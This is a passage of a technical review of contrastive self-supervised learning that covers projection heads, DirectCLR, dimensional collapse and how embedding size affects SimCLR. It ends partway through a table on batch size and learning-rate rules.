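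The head also affects the singular values of $h$. Jing and colleagues computed them for the 2,048-dimensional $h$ on ImageNet's validation images and found that $h$ suffered dimensional collapse without a head, but not with a linear or nonlinear one. Manna and colleagues saw the same sharp drop in singular values without a head on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Barlow Twins without a head collapsed even further than SimCLR, although its loss penalises correlated coordinates.

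The spectrum cannot explain the whole difference in accuracy, because the linear head also prevented the collapse of $h$ but was 5.4 points less accurate than the nonlinear head. The benefit of a head varies between datasets. Manna and colleagues classified each image by its nearest labelled neighbours and found that a head raised accuracy from 84.5% to 86.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.8% to 56.3% on CIFAR-100.

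### DirectCLR

Jing and colleagues argue from their linear theory that if neighbouring layers align during training, the encoder's last layer can supply any rotation a linear head needs. The head then only has to scale directions, which a diagonal matrix can do. The theory also predicts that the head will end up using few directions, so one might as well build it to use only a few.

The simplest head of this kind keeps the first $d_0$ coordinates of $h$ and ignores the others. This is DirectCLR:

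$$z = (h_1, h_2, \dots, h_{d_0})$$

Training scales $z$ to length 1 and applies InfoNCE to it. There are no extra weights to learn, and the linear probe still uses all of $h$. DirectCLR reached 62.7% on ImageNet, slightly above the trainable linear head. The same experiments included several other linear heads:

| Head | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
| Trainable, orthogonal | 52.2 |
| Trainable, diagonal | 60.2 |
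| Trainable, unrestricted | 61.1 |
| Fixed, low-rank | 62.3 |
| Fixed, low-rank and diagonal (DirectCLR) | 62.7 |

Jing and colleagues count the orthogonal head's result as support for their theory, but it also follows from simple geometry. A square orthogonal matrix rotates all the vectors together and leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so the loss is the same as with no head. The 0.7-point difference between the orthogonal head and no head therefore roughly indicates how much results vary between runs. By that standard, the two fixed heads did equally well.

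DirectCLR's result also rules out the explanation that training without a head goes badly because cosine similarities can't be negative. A ResNet-50 ends with a ReLU and an average, so $h$ has no negative coordinates and no two representations can have a cosine similarity below 0. A linear head removes this limit. DirectCLR keeps it, since its $z$ is part of $h$, but still gains 11 points over training without a head.

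It may seem odd that the ignored coordinates of $h$ contain anything useful, as the loss never acts on them directly. The reason is the residual connection, a shortcut that adds a block's input to its output. If $u$ is the input to the encoder's last block, then before averaging over the image the block computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(u + F(u)\right)$$

where $F$ is a short stack of convolutional layers. During training, the gradient reaches only the first $d_0$ coordinates of $h$. Each of these depends, through $F$, on all the coordinates of $u$, so the gradient spreads to all of $u$ as it passes backwards through the block. In the forward direction, the shortcut copies $u$ into $h$, including the coordinates that the loss ignores. Those coordinates therefore carry trained features from one block earlier.

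Two further tests support this account. A probe restricted to the $d_0$ coordinates that the loss uses reached only 47.9%, so much of the useful information is in the other coordinates. When Jing and colleagues chose a new random set of coordinates at every step, accuracy fell to 43.0%, below training without a head. In that version, the loss eventually applies to every coordinate, so none is protected. The choice of $d_0$ is a compromise, because a very small value gives the encoder too little gradient and 2,048 is the same as having no head.

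Restricting the loss to part of $h$ does not help unless the rest of $h$ can hold features. Manna and colleagues tried a harsher version on CIFAR-100, with a 512-dimensional $h$, in which they set the ignored coordinates to zero so that the shortcut could not fill them. Accuracy was 49.4% with 200 active coordinates and 52.5% with 480, compared with 52.8% for plain SimCLR without a head and 53.2% for DirectCLR.

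The last block of DirectCLR's encoder therefore acts as a nonlinear head. Jing and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that their theory cannot fully explain why a nonlinear head prevents dimensional collapse. The theory explains the first 10 points of the improvement better than the remaining five.

### The head as a buffer

Chen and colleagues proposed that the head lets $h$ keep information that a later task may need. The loss is lower when $z$ is the same in both views, so the head can remove anything that augmentation changes, such as an object's colour or orientation.

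To test this, they added rotation, noise and Sobel filtering to SimCLR's augmentations, one at a time. They trained small networks to predict from either $h$ or $z$ which transformation an image had undergone. Both vectors had 2,048 coordinates, so any difference in accuracy was not due to size.

| What to predict | Guessing | From $h$ | From $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
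| Which of four rotations | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or noisy | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

The head removed almost all the information about rotation, though $h$ still contained plenty of it. The head removed very little information about whether an image was in colour, even though the loss also rewards ignoring that. A head therefore discards only some of the information that augmentation changes.

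*Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2020) reconstructed images from the features of MoCo v2, another contrastive method. Features taken before the projection head gave the best reconstructions. Features taken after the head, and features from a network trained without one, kept only the information most useful for telling images apart.

*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes the same effect geometrically. As an image rotates, its representation traces a path, which the paper calls an orbit. A head that ignores rotation must shrink this path towards a point. Chaudhry trained SimCLR with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, rotated 15 images through 12 angles each, and measured the mean squared distance of each path's points from their centre. This distance fell from 0.0225 in $h$ to 0.0010 in $z$, a factor of about 22.

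Most of this compression is a general shrinkage unrelated to rotation. Distances along the paths fell by a factor of 4.76, and distances between class averages fell by a factor of 3.89 (about 23 and 15 when squared). Relative to the distances between classes, the paths shrank by a factor of only 1.22, and that ratio is very uncertain.

Chaudhry also reports that linear probes predicted the angle of rotation with 52.3% accuracy from $h$ and 37.6% from $z$. This confirms Chen and colleagues' finding that the head loses information about rotation, but it does not show how much worse $z$ would be at recognising objects. A two-layer probe reached 43.6% on $z$, so $z$ still held some information about rotation that a linear classifier could not use.

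Compression is a poor measure of lost information, because a probe can largely undo compression by using larger weights. In a vision transformer, a different type of encoder, the head compressed the paths by a factor of about 4,000, but the accuracy of the rotation probe fell only from 40.8% to 34.9%.

Deeper heads seem to widen the gap in probe accuracy between $h$ and $z$. In another of Chaudhry's experiments, as the head went from one layer to two and then three, accuracy on $h$ rose from 68.1% to 73.4% and then 75.2%, while accuracy on $z$ fell from 64.2% to 56.5% and then 51.1%.

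If the head helps by absorbing the loss of information, it should matter less when the training objective removes nothing that the task needs. Results from speaker recognition fit this prediction. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) compared methods for recognising people by their voices and found that SimCLR and MoCo did best without a head. It suggests that separating one sample from another is already close to separating speakers. SwAV, VICReg and DINO, whose losses do not contrast individual samples in this way, did better with a head.

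The other case is supervised contrastive learning, in which all images with the same label are positives. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) kept the head and classified each image by the nearest class average in the head's output space. This matched the accuracy of the usual linear probe on $h$. The labels determined which differences the loss preserved, so $h$ held little useful information that the head's output lacked.

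A head's role depends on the loss, and it can be quite different from absorbing invariance. In published models trained with VICReg and Barlow Twins, Chaudhry found that the head made augmented copies of an image less similar to one another than they were in $h$. Those losses penalise correlated coordinates, and the head apparently spreads the outputs out. DINO trains a network to match a slowly changing copy of itself, and its head compressed rotation paths by about 1,280 times with a vision transformer and about 180 times with a ResNet-50.

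### Why the encoder keeps what the head discards

*Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the usual version of the buffer explanation, in which the head absorbs invariances that would otherwise damage useful features in the encoder. This doesn't explain why the network discards information late, in the head, rather than earlier. The encoder could discard information about rotation, for example, and the loss would be just as low.

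*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* offers one explanation, which Chaudhry summarises as a progressive weighting of features from layer to layer. Training tends to strengthen the features that lower the loss most, and the effect builds up with depth. If every layer halves the strength of a dog's coat colour relative to its shape, colour has an eighth of its original relative strength after three layers. Colour is therefore easier for a probe to use at an earlier layer, even if no layer has removed it completely.

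The linear theory of dimensional collapse gives a similar result for two aligned layers, with a much smaller imbalance after the first layer than after the second. The theoretical comparison in the 2024 paper also uses a small model, with a one-layer encoder and a one-layer head. Real encoders have dozens of layers, and Manna and colleagues found that the change in the spectrum was concentrated in the last layer.

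*Towards the Sparseness of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) makes the related assumption that minimizing the contrastive loss requires only a subset of the features in $h$. It therefore encourages the head to use few of them, which leaves the others free from the loss. DirectCLR does this more crudely, by fixing in advance which coordinates the loss can use.

If distance from the loss were all that mattered, a frozen random head should work as well as a trained one. The evidence is mixed. *Towards Good Practices* froze a randomly initialised nonlinear head throughout MoCo v2's training and found that it still helped. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) concluded from experiments that a fixed head cannot replace a trainable one. These results are compatible if a frozen head provides part of the benefit. Jing and colleagues'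 results fit this explanation, since their fixed low-rank head did slightly better than a trainable linear head but about four points worse than a trainable nonlinear one.

What a trained head learns is still an open question. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) lists over-specialisation to augmentation, lower rank and the filtering of irrelevant information as existing accounts, and examines what heads encode. Its title indicates that they partly encode which objects tend to appear together. For example, if one crop of a street scene shows a car and another shows a traffic light, a head that links the two objects can match the crops.

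### Does the head make training easier?

Another explanation concerns training speed rather than the information in $h$. A loss can curve steeply in some directions and gently in others, and the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is its condition number. Gradient descent converges slowly when this ratio is large. With curvatures of 100 and 1, for example, a learning rate of 0.01 solves the steep direction in one step but needs about 230 steps to reduce the error in the gentle direction tenfold. A learning rate above 0.02 would make the steep direction diverge.

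A head can even out the curvature. If it multiplies the steep direction by 0.1 and leaves the gentle one alone, the curvature at the encoder's output becomes $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$ in the first direction and stays 1 in the second, so both converge at the same rate. Chaudhry proves that a linear head can equalize the curvature at any single point, in as many directions as the loss is curved, and that a nonlinear head can do so approximately along a whole training path.

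These theorems show that suitable heads exist, but not that training finds them. The experiments do not settle this either, because they track the condition number of the representations' covariance rather than that of the loss's curvature. The number they track rose as training went well, which Chaudhry takes to mean that a healthy network needs some unevenness. This interpretation is reasonable, but the rise is not evidence that the head evened out the loss.

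Chaudhry also proved that a linear head with $k$ outputs will eventually limit $h$ to $k$ directions, because weight decay shrinks the parts of $h$ that the head doesn't use. DirectCLR is a linear head that leaves most of $h$ unused, yet $h$ had not collapsed after 100 passes. The predicted shrinkage may be too slow to matter, because the theorem describes the limit of very long training and SimCLR's default weight decay is only $10^{-6}$.

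### Smooth activations and ReLU

Chaudhry also claims that the head's activation function determines whether a collapsed network can recover. By this account, smooth functions such as Swish and GELU, which resemble ReLU but bend gradually, make collapse unstable, while ReLU and purely linear heads do not.

The argument is easiest to follow with one number in place of each vector. Let the head be $z = g(h)$ and the loss $L(z)$. The curvature of the loss as the encoder's output changes is

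$$\frac{d^2}{dh^2}L(g(h)) = L''(z)\,g'(h)^2 + L'(z)\,g''(h)$$

For a squared-error loss, $L''$ is never negative, so the first term, $L''(g')^2$, isn't either. Only the second term, $L'g''$, can make the curvature negative, which would let training reduce the loss by leaving the collapsed state. This term is zero for a linear head, where $g''=0$, and for a ReLU head except at its kinks. With a smooth nonlinear head it can be negative. For example, if $L''=1$, $g'=0.1$, $g''=-0.5$ and $L'=0.1$, the curvature is $0.01-0.05=-0.04$.

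The second term also contains $L'$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output. If $L'=0$ in the same example, the curvature is $+0.01$ and the smooth head has no advantage. Chaudhry's proof assumes this gradient is not zero at collapse, and justifies the assumption for BYOL and SimSiam, where the predictor's output rarely matches its target exactly. The proof also assumes the head adapts much faster than the encoder. These two assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because a head that had fully adapted to a constant input would have brought the gradient close to zero.

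The assumption fails for InfoNCE, because the gradient on the embeddings is zero when every input gets exactly the same output. But InfoNCE's collapsed state is a saddle even without curvature in the head, so a linear or ReLU head is enough, provided that it still passes on differences between its inputs. The theorem's distinction between smooth heads and other heads therefore doesn't carry over to SimCLR.

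Chaudhry's experiments on collapse used a SimSiam-style loss without negatives. They started a ResNet-18 close to collapse by shrinking the head's weights to a tenth of their usual size, and left out batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10, networks with Swish heads regained their spread, while those with ReLU heads stayed where they were unless batch normalisation or a large learning rate helped them. Three details complicate the conclusion:

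- Linear heads eventually drifted out of collapse, and on CIFAR-100 they returned to their starting spread within 20 passes. The theory puts them in the same group as ReLU.
- With a vision transformer, no head of any kind escaped in 20 passes.
- Shrinking the weights may have switched off many ReLU units for every image, if the biases kept their size. Dead units would then be another reason why those networks stayed collapsed.

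The problem of dead units also applies to contrastive training. Smooth activations such as Swish and GELU reduce it because their slope does not vanish for all negative inputs, which is a sensible reason to prefer them in a head without batch normalisation. But SimCLR's standard head uses ReLU and trains well, and these experiments do not show that replacing ReLU would improve a contrastive model.

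### Protecting the last layer without a head

If the damage is mostly in the layer that feeds the loss, it might be enough to protect that layer's weights. Manna and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for this purpose:

$$L = L_{\text{InfoNCE}} + \alpha\,\lVert WW^{\top}-I\rVert^2$$

$W$ is the weight matrix of the last layer, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The penalty is zero when the rows of $W$ all have length 1 and are at right angles. The layer then cannot shrink any output direction to zero or make two outputs identical.

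WeRank, an earlier method from 2024, applies a penalty of this kind to every layer. Manna and colleagues argue that this restricts the encoder too much, since earlier layers need to stretch some directions more than others to form useful features. Penalising one layer is also cheaper. Their comparison gives these accuracies:

| Dataset and design | SimCLR | With WeRank | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
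| ImageNet subset, no head | 45.82 | 44.68 | 46.82 |
| CIFAR-10, no head | 84.5 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100, no head | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10, with head | 86.1 | 86.5 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-100, with head | 56.3 | 56.8 | 57.5 |

The last-layer penalty beat WeRank in four of the five rows. The gain over plain SimCLR on the ImageNet subset is exactly one point, not "more than 1%" as stated in the abstract. Most of the other differences are a few tenths of a point and have no error bars, so they could easily be due to chance.

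In the table, applying the penalty without a head raised the singular values of $h$ in every direction, but improved accuracy by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. Adding a head instead improved it by 1.6 and 3.5 points. Raising the singular values therefore provides only a small part of the head's benefit, especially on CIFAR-100. The rest presumably depends on which features the encoder learns rather than how many directions they occupy.

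Manna and colleagues also argue that a collapsed spectrum does not identify its own cause. A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show this. In both rows below, the layer only rescales each coordinate:

| Variances of the inputs | Scaling by the layer | Variances of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.01 | 1 and 0.0001 |
| 1 and 0.0001 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.0001 |

The output spectra are identical, but in the first row the layer's weights have shrunk a direction, and in the second the layer has passed on a direction that was already weak. In other cases the layers are mismatched, and the last layer draws on directions that the previous layer or the data barely use.

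They present this as a refutation of WeRank's premise that collapse comes from low-rank weights in earlier layers. It shows that such weights are not the only possible cause, but they go too far in claiming that a mismatch can cause collapse even if the earlier weights and features are all well-conditioned. If every direction entering the last layer has substantial variance, that layer has no weak direction to draw on, and by the same algebra only shrinkage in the last layer can cause the collapse.

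Whether the last-layer penalty fixes a collapse depends on the cause. It would fix the first row of the example, because it forbids a scaling of 0.01, but not the second, where the layer's weights already satisfy it. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the spectrum of the layer's input with that of its output, or checking the singular values of the weights.

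## How large should the embedding be?

For SimCLR with a projection head, embedding size matters little over a wide range. Sizes from 32 to 2,048 dimensions gave similar accuracy on ImageNet. An embedding of 128 dimensions can closely approximate but not exactly achieve the ideal arrangement for a large batch. A larger embedding gives the model more directions to use, but training often leaves many of them unused. The hidden width of the head and the width of the encoder's output have clearer effects, and some experiments on "embedding size" change these instead.

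### Three sizes that people call latent size

| Size | SimCLR with a ResNet-50 | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Width of $h$ | 2,048 | What later tasks receive |
| Hidden width of the head | 2,048 | What the head can compute |
| Embedding dimension (length of $z$) | 128 | How many directions the loss can spread images over |

"Latent size" usually means the embedding dimension. Changing it resizes only the projection head's last matrix, which has about 262,000 weights for 128 dimensions and 4.2 million for 2,048. Users discard this matrix after training, so a larger embedding doesn't make the model they keep any larger or slower.

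The width of the head's hidden layer also limits $z$. The head's last layer is linear, so $z$ cannot vary in more directions than the hidden layer does. A head with 256 hidden units and 2,048 outputs produces embeddings that vary in at most 256 directions.

### Tests on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tried seven embedding dimensions from 32 to 2,048, with both linear and nonlinear heads, while keeping $h$ at 2,048 dimensions. Accuracy on $h$ varied little with the embedding dimension and depended more on whether the head was linear or nonlinear.

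A later study agrees, and also shows how a test can give the opposite impression. Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning*, trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes with several losses and heads. One of the losses, VICReg-ctr, is a contrastive version of VICReg that penalises similarity between different images, much as SimCLR does. A linear classifier trained alongside the network reached these accuracies:

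| Hidden layers of the head | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2,048 wide | 64.79 | 64.83 | 65.00 | 64.81 | 64.44 |
| Two, 2,048 wide | 66.95 | 66.91 | 66.98 | 66.93 | 67.18 |
| Two, 8,192 wide | 67.72 | 67.86 | 67.84 | 67.92 | 67.73 |
| Two, as wide as $z$ | 62.87 | 64.95 | 66.21 | 66.93 | 67.73 |

The column headings are embedding dimensions. Accuracy rises by almost five points in the last row, but the hidden layers also grow with $z$ there, so the rise isn't strong evidence for a large embedding. In the other rows, where the hidden layers stay the same size, accuracy changes by less than 0.6 points. Even a 256-dimensional embedding does well if the hidden layers are wide.

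SimCLR improved from 66.33% to 68.6% when Garrido and colleagues gave it VICReg's head. They also retuned the temperature and learning rate and avoided a bug in popular SimCLR code that makes the gradients too small when training runs on several processors, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the head alone.

The original VICReg, which has no negatives, is more sensitive to the size of $z$. With two hidden layers of 8,192 units, its accuracy rose from 65.01% at 256 dimensions to 66.72% at 512 and 68.06% at 1,024, then stayed almost flat up to 8,192. Advice to use very large embeddings with methods that have no negatives does not apply to SimCLR.

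Without a head, $z$ and $h$ are the same vector, so shrinking one shrinks the other. When Manna and colleagues zeroed some of the 512 outputs on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.2% with 200 outputs active, 84.2% with 400 and 84.7% with 480. Reducing the active outputs from 480 to 200 therefore lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

The size of the head can also affect which information stays in $h$. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) used handwritten digits whose colour depended on their domain. Adding a head lowered accuracy, and as the head's dimension grew, a classifier could identify the domain from $h$ more accurately. The paper suggests that the head, rather than the encoder, learns to ignore colour, but notes that the result may not hold for real images.

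### The ideal arrangement of a few images

The loss is lowest when the two views of each image coincide and different images are as far apart as possible. Suppose there are $n$ images, with embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_n$ of length 1. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative:

$$0\le\Big\lVert\sum_i z_i\Big\rVert^2=n+\sum_{i\ne j}z_i^{\top}z_j$$

The last sum has $n(n-1)$ terms, each the cosine of a negative pair, so the average cosine cannot be below $-1/(n-1)$. NT-Xent is lowest when every negative pair has this cosine, an arrangement called a regular simplex. The vectors then add up to zero, which is the only linear dependence among them, so they span $n-1$ dimensions.

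Three images can be placed 120 degrees apart on a circle, which gives each pair the ideal cosine of $-1/2$. With four images, the ideal cosine is $-1/3$ for every pair, which isn't possible on a circle. The best arrangement there is a square, where neighbours have a cosine of 0 and opposite corners have a cosine of $-1$. These average $-1/3$, but they are unequal. Making them all $-1/3$ takes a third dimension, in which the four points form a tetrahedron.

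The shortage of dimensions costs little here:

| Four images, two views each | Loss at temperature 1 | Loss at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Square (two dimensions) | 1.009 | 0.00018 |
| Tetrahedron (three dimensions) | 0.948 | 0.00001 |

Koromilas and colleagues note that when labels define the positives, the simplex's vertices are class averages instead of single images. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 999 dimensions, so supervised contrastive learning with a 128-dimensional $z$ could not reach its ideal arrangement.

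### Why 128 dimensions can be enough

SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images would need 4,095 dimensions to form a simplex, and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would need almost 1.28 million. Nobody uses embeddings of that size. Smaller ones work because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles.

If we choose coordinates so that one unit vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.088 for 128 dimensions. Garrido and colleagues prove that minimizing SimCLR's loss with unlimited negatives leads to the same mean and variance.

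The table below gives the approximate loss for a batch of 4,096 images at a temperature of 0.1, if both views of each image coincide and the images cover the sphere evenly:

| Embedding dimension | Standard deviation of negative cosines | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.177 | 0.98 |
| 128 | 0.088 | 0.44 |
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.34 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.32 |
| 4,095 (simplex) | 0 | 0.32 |

A constant output would give a loss of 9.01. Going from 32 to 128 dimensions lowers the attainable loss by 0.54, but going from 128 to 2,048 lowers it by only 0.11. Real positives do not match perfectly, so actual losses are higher. SimCLR's accuracy was similar even at 32 dimensions, so a lower attainable loss does not necessarily produce a better $h$.

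An embedding can also hold far more vectors than it has dimensions if we allow moderate similarities. Place unit vectors on the sphere one at a time, and never put a new one where its cosine with an earlier vector would exceed $\alpha$. Each vector rules out a cap of the sphere around itself. For $\alpha$ up to about 0.7, the cap covers at most a fraction $(1-\alpha^2)^{d/2}$ of the surface. We can continue until the caps cover everything, so the number of vectors $N$ is at least

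$$N\ge(1-\alpha^2)^{-d/2}$$

For 128 dimensions, this guarantees room for:

| Highest cosine allowed | Number of vectors |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 400 |
| 0.4 | about 70,000 |
| 0.5 | about 99 million |

All of ImageNet's training images would fit geometrically with no two having a cosine similarity above 0.45, but that doesn't guarantee that an encoder can produce such an arrangement from photographs.

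### Limits for very large collections

Most theory about the minimisers of contrastive losses covers two extremes. If there are at least as many dimensions as images, the best arrangement is a simplex. If the dimension is fixed and the number of images goes to infinity, the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues point out in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) that practice falls between the two. Google's SigLIP2, which matches images with captions, uses about 1,000 dimensions for about 10 billion pairs.

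In their analysis, training can adjust the temperature as well as the embeddings. The InfoNCE loss can then approach zero whenever each input is more similar to its own partner than to any negative, which is possible even in very few dimensions. For example, a million images spaced evenly around a circle would meet this condition if both views of each image shared a point. But neighbouring images would have a cosine similarity of about $1-2\times10^{-11}$. The temperature would have to be around a trillionth for such a small gap to affect the loss noticeably, and a tiny disturbance would make a view more similar to a negative than to its partner.

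Extra dimensions widen the margin, which is the gap in similarity between matched and mismatched pairs. Across eight SigLIP models with 768 to 1,152 dimensions, the margin between average similarities rose with dimension (correlation 0.948). But the models with larger embeddings were also larger networks, so embedding size may not be the cause.

The same group studied search systems in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026). A query and a document each have an embedding. With margin $m$, relevant documents have a cosine of at least $m$ with the query, and irrelevant ones at most $-m$. The hardest version of the problem requires that for every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$, some query retrieves exactly that set. An earlier lower bound on the dimension is

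$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/m)}$$

For a million documents, sets of ten and a margin of 0.1, this gives at least 52 dimensions. The 2026 paper tightens the bound for large margins and proves that a dimension proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is necessary and sufficient to get close to the best possible margin. When $k$ is small, going from a million documents to a trillion therefore only about doubles the required dimension. Doubling $k$ also nearly doubles it. The theorem doesn't give a precise constant, so it can't be used to calculate a specific embedding size.

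In SimCLR each view has a single partner, which corresponds to the easy case $k=1$, so having more images is rarely a good reason to enlarge $z$. A better reason is having more overlapping groups that one vector must distinguish, especially when the embedding is used directly, as in search.

Even when an embedding has enough dimensions for a good arrangement, training may not reach it. In the retrieval paper's experiments, InfoNCE needed considerably more dimensions than the sigmoid loss, which is computed on each pair separately, to reach a positive margin within 100,000 steps. The geometry was the same for both losses, so the difference came from training.

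### When too few dimensions suppress a feature

A small embedding can fail in a way that counting images does not reveal, by leaving out a feature that a later task needs. Xue and colleagues prove this for a linear model, $f(x)=Wx+b$, with $p$ outputs. Each input combines a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not) and one irrelevant feature, such as the background, drawn at random from $K-2$ possibilities. All the features are at right angles to one another, and feature $k$ has strength $\phi_k$. The loss is

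$$L=-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^{\top}f(x^+)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^{\top}f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

where $x^+$ is another view of the same input and $x^-$ is any view in the dataset.

Suppose there is no noise and the model uses one output direction for one feature, with output variance $s$ along it. That direction contributes $-2s+s^2$ to the loss, which has a minimum of $-1$ at $s=1$. Every feature can lower the loss by the same amount, so the loss alone doesn't determine which features the model uses. But a feature with variance $\lambda$ in the data needs a squared weight of $1/\lambda$ to reach an output variance of 1, so weaker features need larger weights. The solution with the smallest weights therefore keeps the $p$ strongest features and drops the rest.

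The theorem ranks these $K+1$ values:

$$1,\quad \phi_1^2,\quad \phi_2^2,\quad \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\ \dots,\ \frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}$$

The first value, 1, represents a constant output, which also takes up a dimension under this loss. The rest are the feature variances, starting with $\phi_1^2$ for the class feature. If $p\le K$ and $\phi_1^2$ is not among the $p$ largest values, then with high probability some lowest-loss solution still learns the class feature, but the lowest-loss solution with the smallest weights does not use it at all.

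For example, take three features and three outputs, with a class variance of 0.64, a subclass variance of 1 and a background variance of 0.81. The values are 1, 0.64, 1 and 0.81, so the three outputs represent the largest three, which include the background but not the class feature. The class feature would need a squared weight of 1.56, compared with 1.23 for the background. Four outputs would be enough to represent all four values.

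Xue and colleagues ran gradient descent on this kind of data, with a class variance of 0.64 and various background variances. The model lost the class feature when the background variance exceeded 0.64. At exactly 0.64, only some runs learned it. The same threshold appeared with 50 features and 50 outputs.

They then trained neural networks on images with extra channels of random bits, as in the earlier experiments on feature suppression. On handwritten digits, larger embeddings reduced the suppression, but with 15 bits it persisted even in large ones. For CIFAR-10 they used two random bits and a ResNet-18 of varying width, and measured accuracy on the ten classes:

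| Encoder | Width of $h$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 32 | 34.38 |
| Very narrow, with a wider last block | 512 | 58.12 |
| Standard width | 512 | 71.96 |
| Twice the standard width | 1,024 | 76.69 |

These results follow the trend the theorem predicts, but they concern the width of the encoder rather than the length of $z$. The two encoders with 512 outputs differ by almost 14 points, so the width of the earlier layers matters too. A wider encoder would also tend to classify better without any random bits, so part of the gain may be unrelated to suppression.

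This helps reconcile the theorem with SimCLR's results. The linear model has no head, so later tasks cannot use any feature that its $p$ outputs omit. In SimCLR, a short $z$ can omit a feature that $h$ retains, so the theorem is a better argument against a narrow $h$ than against a 128-dimensional $z$. The theorem also uses a different loss from SimCLR's and applies only if training finds the solution with the smallest weights.

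### When extra dimensions stay empty

A larger $z$ can span more directions, but training may not use them all. Garrido and colleagues plotted the spectra of 512-dimensional embeddings for SimCLR and two variants. SimCLR's singular values dropped at around 256 dimensions. They dropped at around 64 in a variant that squares the cosines, while a variant that takes their absolute values used almost all 512. These changes made little difference to accuracy on $h$.

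Unused dimensions also explain the spread of the cosines. If embeddings cover only $r$ directions evenly, the cosines of negative pairs have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt r$, whatever the length of $z$. That is 0.063 for 256 directions, compared with 0.044 if all 512 were in use. Consistent with this, Garrido and colleagues found the widest spread in the variant that had collapsed most.

The projection head's input, $h$, may itself span few directions. *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports dimensional collapse in both $h$ and $z$ when SimCLR is trained from scratch. A linear head cannot give $z$ more directions than $h$ has, however many outputs we add. A nonlinear head can, but the extra directions are functions of information already in $h$.

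The number of directions in use and the fraction in use can point in opposite directions:

| SimCLR embedding | Directions in use | Fraction in use |
|---|---|---|
| 128 dimensions (Jing and colleagues) | about 98 | 77% |
| 512 dimensions (Garrido and colleagues) | about 256 | 50% |

The larger embedding has collapsed more when judged by the fraction, but it varies in more than twice as many directions. The two runs used different training settings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. The count of directions better indicates how much variety an embedding can hold, while the fraction shows whether available space is left unused. Manna and colleagues add that even the count is misleading when comparing $h$ with $z$, because the two vectors differ in size and purpose.

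### Choosing a size

For images like those in ImageNet and a nonlinear head, 128 dimensions is a good starting point. Sizes up to 2,048 add little compute and seem harmless, but there is little evidence that they improve accuracy. Extra capacity is more useful in the head's hidden layers. In the VICReg-ctr experiments with 256-dimensional embeddings, going from one hidden layer to two raised accuracy by more than two points, and widening both layers from 2,048 to 8,192 units added another 0.77 points.

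If nearly every direction of $z$ is in use, the embedding dimension may be limiting the model, and a larger one is worth trying. If many are unused, the cause is more likely to be augmentation, slow learning of weak directions or a narrow hidden layer, and enlarging $z$ will probably add more unused directions. A fair test is to train the same model at two embedding sizes, such as 128 and 512, with the encoder and hidden layers unchanged, and compare both probe accuracy on $h$ and the number of directions in use in $z$.

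The embedding size needs more care when there is no projection head or when the application keeps $z$, because any feature missing from the vector is then lost. For supervised contrastive learning, a natural target is one dimension fewer than the number of classes. For VICReg, the results favour at least 1,024 dimensions. Most of these comparisons measure classification accuracy on ImageNet, so they are weak evidence for tasks that depend on finer detail, such as telling apart two individuals of the same species.

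## How do batch size and temperature change the risk?

With one image per batch, SimCLR has no negatives, so its loss and gradient are always zero. The encoder therefore doesn't collapse, but it learns nothing, and only weight decay changes its weights.

A batch of two or more images gives the contrastive loss negatives to compare. Smaller batches usually lower accuracy, mostly because the model learns more slowly or noisily. Some dimensional collapse occurs in very small batches, though the number of negatives may not be the main cause. Temperature affects collapse more directly. A high temperature weakens the pressure to spread embeddings across many directions, and a very low one makes the loss depend on a few close negatives.

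### SimCLR's accuracy with 256 to 8,192 images

Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet with six batch sizes and two rules for the learning rate. One rule makes the rate proportional to the batch size, the other to its square root. Both give 4.8 for a batch of 4,096, but for a batch of 256 they give 0.3 and 1.2. The table has linear-probe accuracy under each rule after 100, 400 and 800 passes through the data:

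| Batch size | Proportional, 100 | Proportional, 400 | Proportional, 800 | Square root, 100 | Square root, 400 | Square root, 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
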